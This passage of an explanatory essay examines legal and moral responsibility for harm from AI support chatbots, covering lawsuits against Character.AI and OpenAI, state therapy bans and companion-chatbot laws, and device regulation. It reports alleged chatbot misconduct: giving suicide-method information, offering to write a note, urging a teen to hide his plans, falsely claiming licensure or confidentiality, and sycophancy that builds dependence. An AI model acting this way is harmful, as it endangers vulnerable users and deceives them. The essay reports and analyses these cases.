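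Friends and partners could say whether they felt closer to the participant or more shut out. A second comparison could test the chatbot's design by giving half of its users a version that helps them plan a conversation with a particular person. If those users talked to more people, developers would have a good reason to build chatbots that way, but if the users switched to a more comforting product instead, relying on design alone would be much harder.

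## Who is responsible when AI support does harm

A patient harmed by a therapist can sue, complain to a licensing board, or both. Someone who believes a chatbot has harmed them has no such board and must persuade a court that the company owed them a legal duty. Since 2024, bereaved families, former users and state attorneys general in the United States have been trying to do that.

### What a therapist answers for

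American therapists need a state licence, and a licensing board can suspend it even if no patient sues. They also owe patients a duty of care, which means treating them as a reasonably competent therapist would. A patient who sues for malpractice must show that the therapist fell below that standard and that this caused an injury. A bad outcome isn't enough, since patients of excellent therapists sometimes die by suicide.

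Therapists must also keep what they hear confidential, with exceptions that they explain at the start of treatment. *Forensic Violations and Therapeutic Shortcomings in the Use of AI Chatbots* (2026), an editorial in a psychiatry journal, notes that these exceptions include a patient's intention to kill themselves or someone else. Sometimes a therapist has a duty to act on such a threat. In the best-known case, *Tarasoff*, a patient told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The Supreme Court of California held in 1976 that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim when a patient poses a serious danger of violence.

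Most of these duties fall on nobody when the support comes from a general-purpose chatbot. Chatbots have no professional licence that could be revoked, although some have told users that they are licensed. In June 2025 a coalition of consumer groups asked the attorneys general of all 50 states and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Character.AI and Meta for enabling the unlicensed practice of medicine. Some of these companies' chatbots had also told users that their chats were confidential, although the privacy policies allowed the companies to use chats for training and marketing. If a user describes a plan to hurt someone, software may detect it, but no one has taken that user on as a patient.

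A weaker duty of care still applies, because companies generally have to take reasonable care that their products don't injure people. Courts can ask expert witnesses what a competent therapist does when a patient mentions suicide, but there is no settled standard for how a general-purpose chatbot should respond. Wysa, a therapy chatbot, is labelled as a supplement to care from a licensed professional. This leaves the duties with the professional, but some users may not have one.

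Simply applying a therapist's duties to AI companies would have a drawback, because some people prefer a listener without them. A man who worries that a therapist would send him to hospital may tell ChatGPT things he tells nobody else. If companies had to report every such message, he might stop.

### Control after release

Voinea, Register and colleagues (2026), in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users*, offer a moral argument for holding companies responsible. Their title alludes to Goethe's *The Sorrows of Young Werther*, a 1774 novel that people blamed for a wave of imitative suicides. The researchers treat talking to a chatbot as a way of engaging with a fictional character, and compare it with reading a novel or playing a video game. One difference is that AI companies keep some control over a chatbot after release and can monitor how people use it. Voinea and colleagues conclude that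 the companies are morally responsible when a chatbot's use leads to harm, even though they can't perfectly control what it produces.

A chatbot company can come close to identifying which users are in despair and taking the chatbot away from them, neither of which Goethe could do with his readers and his book. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes a woman's claim that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her while it fuelled his delusions about her. OpenAI suspended his account in April 2026, on the day it says it first heard of the situation. A judge then ordered the company to keep the account locked for several weeks and hand over copies of his chats.

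A company that could have intervened is blameworthy only if a reasonable company would have looked for danger and stepped in. A phone company could listen for callers in distress, but most people are glad that it doesn't. Expecting a company to look is easier to defend for chatbots, because the software already processes every message to reply, so an automatic check for danger gives the company little information it doesn't already have. Letting staff read the flagged conversations is a greater intrusion.

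The comparison with fiction suits Character.AI better than ChatGPT. A woman who asks ChatGPT about her divorce wants advice rather than role-play, and people who give advice usually bear more responsibility for what they say than novelists do.

A company's responsibility for harm done by its chatbot depends on whether it could foresee that kind of harm, even if it couldn't foresee the chatbot's exact words. Similarly, a restaurant that leaves chicken out overnight is responsible for the illness that follows, even though it couldn't foresee which customer would fall ill. *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* (2025), filed by the parents of a teenager who died by suicide, cites tests that OpenAI published in August 2025. GPT-4o handled requests for self-harm instructions correctly every time when testers sent a single message, but only 73.5% of the time in longer conversations. If OpenAI could have run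 the longer tests before release, it could have found the problem then. In October 2025, OpenAI also published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning, and since then it has been hard for any large chatbot company to claim that it couldn't foresee such conversations.

A company can foresee a failure without being able to prevent it. Even if it tests thoroughly and fixes what it finds, it will still release a chatbot that sometimes replies badly. Whether it should have released the chatbot then depends on how much good the chatbot does everyone else. Colby's side wanted to ask that question from the start.

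A company might also reply that an adult user chose to rely on the chatbot. This argument matters for many of the lawsuits. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists the ages of five people whose families sued OpenAI over their deaths, and three were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48. But choosing to use a service doesn't mean accepting negligence in how it is provided. Cheng's experiments also found that people trust a flattering chatbot more and are more inclined to return to it. A company that trains a chatbot in a way that makes users rely on it can't treat their reliance as entirely their own choice. Someone in a suicidal crisis may also be unable to weigh the risks.

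The reply works much better for ordinary regrets. The woman who asked the AI to write an apology to her sister, read it and pressed send is responsible for sending it. Holding the company responsible for every message like hers would treat adults as though they couldn't run their own lives. A user's share of responsibility doesn't have to reduce the company's, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity.

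### The clinician who recommends a chatbot

Courts do not seem to have settled what a clinician owes a patient after recommending a chatbot, but prescriptions are a reasonable guide. A doctor is to blame for prescribing a drug that the patient's other conditions make dangerous, but not for a contaminated batch of pills. A psychologist who suggests a chatbot to a patient with mild anxiety, explains its limits and asks about it at the next session has done what anyone could expect. If the chatbot then produces something dangerous and out of character, the company is responsible. A psychologist who suggests the same chatbot to a patient with a history of mania, and never mentions it again, shares the blame.

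A clinician's share of the responsibility grows with their involvement. A therapist who follows Allen Frances's advice to help write the chatbot's instructions is responsible for those instructions. A clinic that tells patients it reads their chats takes on a duty to read them promptly. These duties could discourage clinicians from asking about chatbots, but it would be hard to defend a therapist who knows that a suicidal patient talks to one every night and doesn't ask about its replies.

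### The legal routes

According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), plaintiffs are applying familiar legal doctrines to a new situation. They mostly use four of these doctrines.

| Route | What the plaintiff must show | What the company is likely to dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The company didn't take reasonable care, and this caused an injury | Whether it owed the user that care, and whether it caused the injury |
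| Defective design | The product's design was unsafe, however careful the company was, and caused an injury | Whether a chatbot counts as a product |
| Failure to warn | The company knew or could have known of a danger, gave no adequate warning, and so caused an injury | Which dangers it knew of, and whether a warning would have changed anything |
| Deceptive marketing | The company's claims about the product were likely to mislead people | Whether the claims were false |

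Under California law, a product's design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Pointing to a safer design helps a plaintiff under the second test. The Raines argue that ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text, so OpenAI could have made it end conversations about self-harm. The comparison works well for requests for dangerous information, which a chatbot can refuse just as easily. It is weaker for the rest of the conversation, because cutting off a suicidal person at night could also do harm.

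National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls ChatGPT a software-based service rather than a product. The distinction matters because strict liability for a bad design generally applies to products. Someone injured by a service usually has to prove that the provider was careless.

In four of the cases against OpenAI, the plaintiffs also claim negligence based on the breach of a criminal law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, all four allege that the company broke California's law against deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and one also alleges manslaughter. It will be hard to prove that OpenAI acted deliberately, because its written policy required the chatbot to refuse requests for help with suicide.

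The most far-reaching defence is that a chatbot's words are speech protected by the First Amendment to the US Constitution. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* presents the argument that creators shouldn't have to fear a jury just because a tiny fraction of their audience behaves harmfully. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, replies in the article that the Constitution doesn't protect all speech, and that some states make it a crime to tell a person to commit suicide. Courts have generally protected books and songs from lawsuits over suicides. Unlike a book or song written for a general audience, though, a chatbot's reply is written for one person, who may have just described a plan to die.

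Companies may also invoke Section 230, a federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what others post on them, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes. The law seems a poor fit, because the families are complaining about the chatbot's own replies.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She alleged that its chatbots emotionally and sexually abused him, that he became obsessed with them, and that this led to his death. She also sued Google and Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas.

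According to Futurism, the defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, mainly arguing that chatbot output is protected speech even if it allegedly leads to a suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused. She wasn't prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. She also allowed the product claims to proceed where they were about defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. That distinction may be hard to maintain, because a chatbot's design affects users mainly through what the chatbot writes. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, stressed that the judge had kept Google and the two founders in the case.

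The ruling only allowed Garcia to try to prove her allegations, and she never had to, because Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle her case along with several similar ones. A settlement sets no precedent, as AI Productivity points out, so other courts can learn from Judge Conway's reasoning but still have no verdict to refer to.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to depend on it, gave him information about suicide methods and offered to help write a note. They also allege that it advised him against opening up to his mother and urged him to keep his plans hidden when he wanted someone to discover them and stop him. Besides damages, the parents want a court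 to make OpenAI verify users' ages, refuse questions about self-harm methods and warn of psychological dependency, according to Carrier Management (2025).

Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) summarises OpenAI's answer to the court, which denies that ChatGPT caused the death. The company says Adam had told ChatGPT of suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it, that the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he said people had ignored his cries for help. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI also lists his "misuse" and "unauthorized use" of the product among possible causes. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, objected that this blames Adam for using ChatGPT as it was programmed to work. Edelson has a point, since a company that knows millions of teenagers use its product should expect some to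 break its terms.

In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court grouped *Raine* with eleven other cases against OpenAI (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. The judge paused all twelve cases until a trial judge took over. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more lawsuits in October and expected them to join the group. One of the new lawsuits concerns a 15-year-old who, according to his family, had no history of mental health problems. As of October, no court had decided whether OpenAI is liable for Adam's death.

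Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused in April to dismiss or pause a related lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in two deaths, because the state cases wouldn't resolve all of its claims.

### Florida and eight other states

In June 2026 Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, according to Rinkerman (2026), and its attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation. The civil suit is based on Florida's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices and on common law. The state wants to hold Altman personally liable, alleging "utter disregard for the risk to human life".

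OpenAI's defence in a private lawsuit in Florida suggests how it may respond. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI argues it had no way of knowing about the shooter's plans and no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped the attack. OpenAI is essentially arguing that *Tarasoff* doesn't apply to chatbots.

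On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. Their main allegation, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026) in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states also say ChatGPT has encouraged delusions, given dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. They cite its sycophancy and imitation of emotion as evidence that OpenAI intended to make users dependent, and they accuse the company of using children's data without proper consent. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry. Including Florida's suit, cases are now before nine state courts, none of which had ruled on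 the allegations when Bernard and Hendrix wrote, four days after the new filings.

The states also list harm to critical thinking among their complaints. This is the claim in the lawsuits closest to the worry about over-delegation, and it would probably fail in a private lawsuit. Courts compensate people for injuries, and someone who has gradually stopped working out their own feelings would struggle to show when the injury happened or how it harmed them.

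### Why it is hard to prove that a chatbot caused a suicide

The Raines must show that ChatGPT's design was a substantial factor in their son's death, which means it made a real contribution but need not have been the only cause. Courts traditionally treated suicide as a person's independent act, so they didn't hold anyone else responsible. They have made exceptions, such as for hospitals and jails that had the person in their care.

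Most suicides have several causes, and someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts already has them. It also isn't obvious which alternative to compare with what happened. In its answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI invites the court to ask whether Adam might have died even if he had never used ChatGPT. A claim about design depends instead on whether he would have died if ChatGPT had refused to discuss methods and urged him to tell his mother. He could have been at high risk already and still have survived if the chatbot had been better designed. Suicidal crises often pass, and people who can't get one lethal method often don't look for another, so a single reply during a crisis could affect whether someone survives.

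Statistics are unlikely to settle an individual case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a faulty chatbot raises suicides in a group of users from 100 a year to 130. It has caused 30 of the 130 deaths, or 23%. But in a civil case the plaintiff must usually show that something is more likely than not, so if each family had only these statistics, all 130 would lose. If R is the risk with the chatbot divided by the risk without it, the probability that it caused any given death is

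(R − 1)/R

which passes one half only when R is above 2. Nobody has measured R for any chatbot. Families therefore depend on evidence about the individual, which mostly means the conversations. State lawsuits over deceptive marketing largely avoid the problem, since a state generally doesn't have to prove that a misleading claim led to a particular death.

People can disagree about responsibility even when they have the full transcript. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed Adam to help more than 100 times. The Raines allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Both counts could be accurate. But the number of referrals doesn't show that they were likely to work, and none of the 53 people in Ajmani's crisis survey reported contacting a helpline that a chatbot had recommended. The flags show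 that the danger was detectable, although the Raines also allege that the software scored Adam's last image, which showed clear danger, at 0% risk.

### Records that would help

Adam's parents learned of his conversations only because they searched his devices after he died. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family's lawsuit quoted selectively from the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal. In other cases a family may never find the conversations, or a user may have deleted them.

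To trace responsibility, an investigator would also need to know which version of the model wrote each reply, what instructions and stored memories it used, how the safety software scored each message, and what happened next. For example, if OpenAI's software produced the 377 flags while Adam was alive, as his parents allege, the company had a warning and did too little in response. If someone generated them after his death with the same tool, they show only what the company could have known. Pre-release test results would help establish whether the company knew of the fault, and a log of later changes would show how quickly it acted.

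Companies have an incentive not to look for suicidal users, because each record of danger could become evidence against them. A company that never looks can more easily say it didn't know. Failure-to-warn law partly corrects this by covering dangers a company could have known about as well as those it did know about. Courts could go further and treat a missing safety log as a reason to doubt the company's account.

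Users have reasons to want fewer records, since logs of their conversations could be used in a divorce case. One compromise would be to keep the safety scores and the software's responses for several years, but keep users' own words only briefly unless the system detects serious danger. Users could also name someone who may see their conversations if they die. A teenager hiding his distress from his parents might not name them, so for minors a court or an independent investigator would need access too.

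## What the law forbids, permits and requires

Lawsuits deal with harm after it has happened, but since 2025 American states have also set different rules for AI support in advance. Illinois and Nevada reserve therapy for licensed professionals. Utah, California and New York let companies offer chatbots for support or companionship if they meet certain conditions, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine. Medical regulators would accept a chatbot that treats patients if its maker showed that it works, but makers can usually avoid this requirement by not claiming to treat anything.

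### Laws that reserve therapy for people

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, which took effect in August 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The ban expressly includes therapy by "Internet-based artificial intelligence". The Act defines therapy as any service provided to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. The state can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation.

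Clinicians in Illinois may use AI for scheduling, billing, keeping therapy notes and finding referrals. They may also have it draft a treatment plan, which they must review and approve. If they use AI with recorded or transcribed sessions, the client must first agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. Clinicians may not let AI detect emotions or mental states, or have any therapeutic conversation with a client.

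That last rule excludes much of what advocates of supervised use want. A therapist who took Allen Frances's advice and set up a chatbot to coach an anxious patient between sessions would probably break it. (The act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so it is unclear how these limits apply to psychiatrists.)

The same patient could probably still use ChatGPT on her own. The act doesn't mention general-purpose chatbots, and the word "improve" is broad enough that it could cover them, but the act exempts public self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. OpenAI doesn't sell ChatGPT as therapy, so it has a good argument that the exemption applies, although a court might doubt that an interactive program counts as "material". The argument would be much weaker for a chatbot that calls itself a therapist.

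The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies to offer AI "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. This covers Therabot, a therapy chatbot, but not general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT. Companies also may not claim that their AI can provide such care, or knowingly program it to call itself a therapist, counsellor or doctor. This rule applies to general-purpose chatbots too. Clinicians, including psychiatrists, may use AI only for administrative work, and public schools may not use it to do a counsellor's mental health work. Companies face penalties of up to $15,000 per violation.

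Nevada's legislators seem to have expected people to use chatbots anyway. The same act requires a state agency to publish recommended practices for people who might use AI while seeking relief from a mental health condition.

*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont as five more states with such laws. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, November 2026) counts all seven as having bans, but the laws vary a lot. Vermont prohibits AI from delivering mental health services independently. Tennessee prohibits only AI that advertises or presents itself as a qualified mental health professional.

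Colorado's rules also stop short of a full ban. According to the official summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), AI may hold a therapeutic conversation with a client if the clinician takes part in real time. Companies may not present AI as psychotherapy, or imply that users' data is as confidential as it would be with a therapist. They may offer coaching, journaling or "therapeutic homework" through a tool that doesn't diagnose or treat disorders and discloses that it is no substitute for clinical care. A developer could therefore probably keep many of a therapy chatbot's exercises while dropping the claim that it treats depression.

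### Whether bans protect people

Bans usefully stop companies from using a profession's reputation without accepting its duties. They may also remove some bad products, such as the chatbots presented as therapists that did worse than general-purpose models in the 2025 tests by Moore's team.

*Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear*, a commentary from the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, argues that Nevada may be prematurely denying its residents a safe and effective treatment. How much they lose depends on what they use instead. If ChatGPT relieves depression about as well as a therapy chatbot, as the small ChatMind trial suggested, people who switch to it lose little, but the ban also gives them little protection. If specialised chatbots are better, as the Nancy trial suggested, the ban leaves users with less relief and a product that nobody tested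 as a treatment.

A ban on AI therapy also doesn't supply any therapists. *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, a press release from the office of Senator Steve Padilla, acknowledges that nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers. Padilla wrote SB 903, a 2026 bill that would have prohibited AI therapy. It would have let AI score a mental health questionnaire but required a professional to interpret the result, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The bill passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 74–1, according to LegiScan's *Mental health professionals* (2026), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September.

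The Illinois ban also gives developers no way to win approval for a therapy chatbot by proving that it is safe and works, as manufacturers can for a new drug. A developer couldn't offer a therapy chatbot directly to the public even if it did better than human therapists in large trials. That makes sense if therapy requires another person, as Weizenbaum thought, but not if the worry is only that chatbots are untested.

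The act also exempts religious counselling and peer support, so an unlicensed volunteer who has recovered from depression may comfort somebody who is depressed now. These exemptions suggest that legislators were considering more than qualifications. They may have thought it mattered that the volunteer is a person, or they may just not have wanted to regulate churches and support groups.

### Disclosure and crisis duties

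Utah allows mental health chatbots under conditions. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) requires them to disclose that they are AI before first use, after a week's absence and whenever a user asks. Companies may not sell what users type, or use it to choose which other products to advertise to them. The state can fine companies up to $2,500 per violation. According to Counsel Stack's *Mental health chatbots*, a company that follows a suitable written policy and keeps the required documentation also has a defence against certain charges under Utah's professional licensing law. Illinois, by contrast, uses licensing to keep chatbots out of therapy.

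The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), usually called SB 243, requires operators to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was. Operators must also have a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) requires a notice that the chatbot is not human at the start of an interaction, at most once a day, and every three hours if the interaction continues.

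Whether these duties apply to ChatGPT depends on each law's definitions. New York's are in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025).

| State | Chatbots covered | Is ChatGPT covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Generative AI for conversations like those with a therapist, if the company claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that it can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition | Arguable, since many people already use it this way |
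| California | AI that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, unless people use it only for purposes such as customer service or productivity | Probably, since people also use it for company |
| New York | AI designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue | Doubtful, since the law excludes AI designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help |

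In 2026 many more states, both Democratic and Republican, regulated companion chatbots. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) counts new laws on companion chatbots or similar products in six states controlled by Democrats and eight controlled by Republicans. Some of these laws require hourly reminders for minors, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). California passed SB 1119, which requires independent child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets children sue if a violation causes them actual harm, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). In October, New York added restrictions on chatbot behaviour considered unsafe for children, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

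The federal government may challenge some state laws. Nelson Mullins, a law firm, reports that a December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to fight state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold funding from states with onerous AI laws.

Notices that a chatbot isn't human mostly repeat what users already know, and in Cheng's experiments knowing it didn't seem to protect people from flattery. A notice would probably be more useful if it told users something they might get wrong, such as that nobody is reading their messages or that a court could demand them. Colorado's rule about confidentiality is closer to this.

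A reminder every three hours will also miss most people, since few seem to talk to a chatbot for that long. It could reach someone who talks to a companion chatbot all night, and that person may well be at more risk. But it won't reach someone who asks ChatGPT for a verdict on every family quarrel, which might take only thirty seconds each time. None of the five state laws passed in 2025 requires a chatbot to leave any of the thinking to its users.

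Crisis referrals are easier to defend, since they take almost no effort to provide and could save a life, but nobody in Ajmani's crisis survey reported acting on one. From July 2027, California will require operators to report how many referral notices they issue each year. A high number could mean that many users are in danger, that the software is good at detecting them, or that it shows a helpline even to people who use phrases like "killing me" figuratively. The number of people who contacted someone afterwards would be more useful, but companies would need users' help to find it out.

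### When a chatbot counts as a medical device

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges this largely from what the maker says about the product. If a company sells the same language model in two apps, one to help people unwind after work and the other to treat major depression, only the second clearly needs the FDA's authorisation, although both might give identical replies to the same message. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences notes that general-purpose and wellness tools are often not regulated as devices, even when people use them in ways that closely resemble clinical care.

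The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed generative AI for mental health on 6 November 2025. The agency had not yet authorised any device of this kind. It asked the committee to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression who didn't want to see a therapist. It then asked what would change if people could get the chatbot without a prescription, if it diagnosed them, or if it treated children. The members discussed the risks of each version and the evidence and monitoring it would need. The committee can only advise, so the meeting created no new rules.

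The agency has since taken two steps that give some companies more freedom. In December 2025 it announced a pilot programme that could let selected makers supply digital devices for certain chronic conditions, including behavioural health conditions, and collect patient data before the devices are authorised. In January 2026 it updated its guidance on low-risk wellness products, which it generally leaves alone if they make only modest claims, such as helping people manage stress. Neither step settled what a maker would have to prove about a chatbot meant to treat depression.

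Device rules can also discourage the companies that try hardest to comply. Alison Darcy told the American Academy that Woebot had a safety committee chaired by an outside physician, a head of monitoring with a doctorate, and staff who documented every safety event. She concluded that companies may be tempted to behave as if they weren't regulated when doing the right thing is "prohibitively expensive and painfully slow". Woebot closed its app in June 2025, and Darcy largely blamed the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

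Even this system may have missed many serious adverse events. Darcy reports that more than 1.5 million people used Woebot and that the company detected none. But about 14 in every 100,000 Americans die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 17 users would have died by suicide while using Woebot, even if each used it for only a month and it had no effect on them. The company probably had no way of learning about most such events. Regulators who want to monitor chatbots after approval will have the same difficulty unless they can follow up with users.

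### The same product in Britain and the European Union

Britain and the EU also decide what counts as a device mainly from the maker's intended purpose, so a general-purpose chatbot usually falls outside device law. But in Britain, the maker of a product that claims to treat depression must register it with the medicines regulator. To supply it to the National Health Service in England, the maker must also meet a clinical safety standard, DCB0129, by listing the hazards and documenting how it has reduced them.

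In the EU, treatment software generally needs a certificate from an independent body. The EU's AI Act classes AI medical devices that need this certificate as high-risk. The American Academy describes the act as putting mental health applications in this class, with review before sale and monitoring afterwards, but a wellness app that doesn't need a certificate may avoid it. The high-risk rules may also be delayed. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reports a political agreement in the EU to simplify parts of the act, and the European Commission had proposed postponing these rules for AI in products such as medical devices until as late as August 2028.

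The AI Act has some rules for chatbots that make no medical claims. Providers must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The Act also bans using AI to exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability in a way that distorts a person's behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. This ban could cover a companion app that manipulates a disabled user into staying, though a violation would be hard to prove.

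Companies can also leave a market, as Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, did in Britain. Dutta Roy (2026), in *We Need Political Philosophy for Mental Health Chatbots*, takes this as a sign that companies retreat from markets faster than democratic institutions can develop. Former Ash users in Britain can still talk to ChatGPT about the same problems.

### What psychologists' own association advises

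The American Psychological Association's position is close to the case for limited, supervised use. In a November 2025 health advisory, it told people not to rely on chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for a qualified professional. It also called for better research and regulation, stronger protection of users' data, and a ban on AI posing as a licensed professional. Since many patients will use chatbots anyway, the association also advises clinicians on how to talk to patients about it in *Discussing AI use in therapy*.

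This advice is sensible. It can't bind AI companies, but it may influence what courts and licensing boards expect of a competent therapist. If asking patients about chatbots becomes normal, a therapist who never asks will find that harder to excuse.

### Who should set the limits

Professional bodies have also helped to write the laws. In *AI regulation in Nevada*, the state's association of social workers, NASW-NV, says it "led the charge" for Nevada's law. The California Legislature's *Mental health professionals*, an analysis of SB 903, lists associations of psychologists and family therapists and a health workers' union among the bill's sponsors. National Law Review's *Illinois Bans AI Therapy, Preserves Human Oversight in Care* (2025) quotes a statement that the Illinois law was meant to protect patients while "also protecting the jobs" of the state's behavioural health providers.

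Therapists know better than most people what can go wrong in therapy, and legislators would be foolish not to consult them. But therapists also compete with chatbots. People on waiting lists would gain or lose most from a ban, and unlike therapists, they have no professional association to represent them.

Dutta Roy, who works on AI at the health-care company Kaiser Permanente, argues that the central question is whether the institutions that set limits on chatbots are legitimate, as well as whether the chatbots have the right values. Medical ethics usually starts from a patient who consents to a particular treatment from a clinician. In the case of Sewell Setzer, the boy whose mother sued Character.AI, there was no clinician, and a 14-year-old's click on the terms of service wasn't meaningful consent. The company had already made the important decisions, such as allowing romantic characters,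 when it designed the product.

Dutta Roy compares the answers of two philosophers. One of them, John Rawls, would have people choose the rules without knowing whether they would be a suicidal teenager, a parent, an engineer or an investor. Rawls also held that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off. Dutta Roy concludes that Character.AI fails this test, because the company and the typical user benefited while a suicidal adolescent bore the burden.

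That seems right about romantic characters for children, but the test is less decisive for AI support in general. Someone choosing rules this way might also turn out to be a suicidal woman with no therapist, who gets through the night because a chatbot talked to her. She is as badly off as anyone, and she could die under a strict ban. We can't use Rawls's test to choose between protecting her access and protecting the teenager from a bad reply without evidence of how often each case occurs, and nobody has good figures.

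The political theorist Danielle Allen would also ask who had power when the rules were made. On Dutta Roy's reading of Allen, users' satisfaction with a product isn't enough if they had no part in shaping it, and bereaved parents who testify to the Senate are heard only after the harm is done. Dutta Roy would regulate chatbots by what they do, with stricter requirements for treatment than for journaling. This would partly close the gap left by relying on makers' claims. An independent council of users, clinicians, ethicists, young people and underserved communities would have the power to delay a product's launch.

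Such a council would also have to decide who speaks for users, and a long delay could harm people who have no other help. State legislators already have some legitimacy because voters elected them. Dutta Roy admits that the institutions Allen's view requires don't yet exist for global platforms, and that adolescents are dying in the meantime. Adopting decent rules through an imperfect process may therefore be better than waiting for those institutions.

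Legitimacy is a harder question for the companies. When OpenAI decided how ChatGPT should answer questions about break-ups, it set a rule for hundreds of millions of people, far more than live in the seven states with bans combined. It was probably a good rule, but users didn't vote on it, and OpenAI can change it without asking them.
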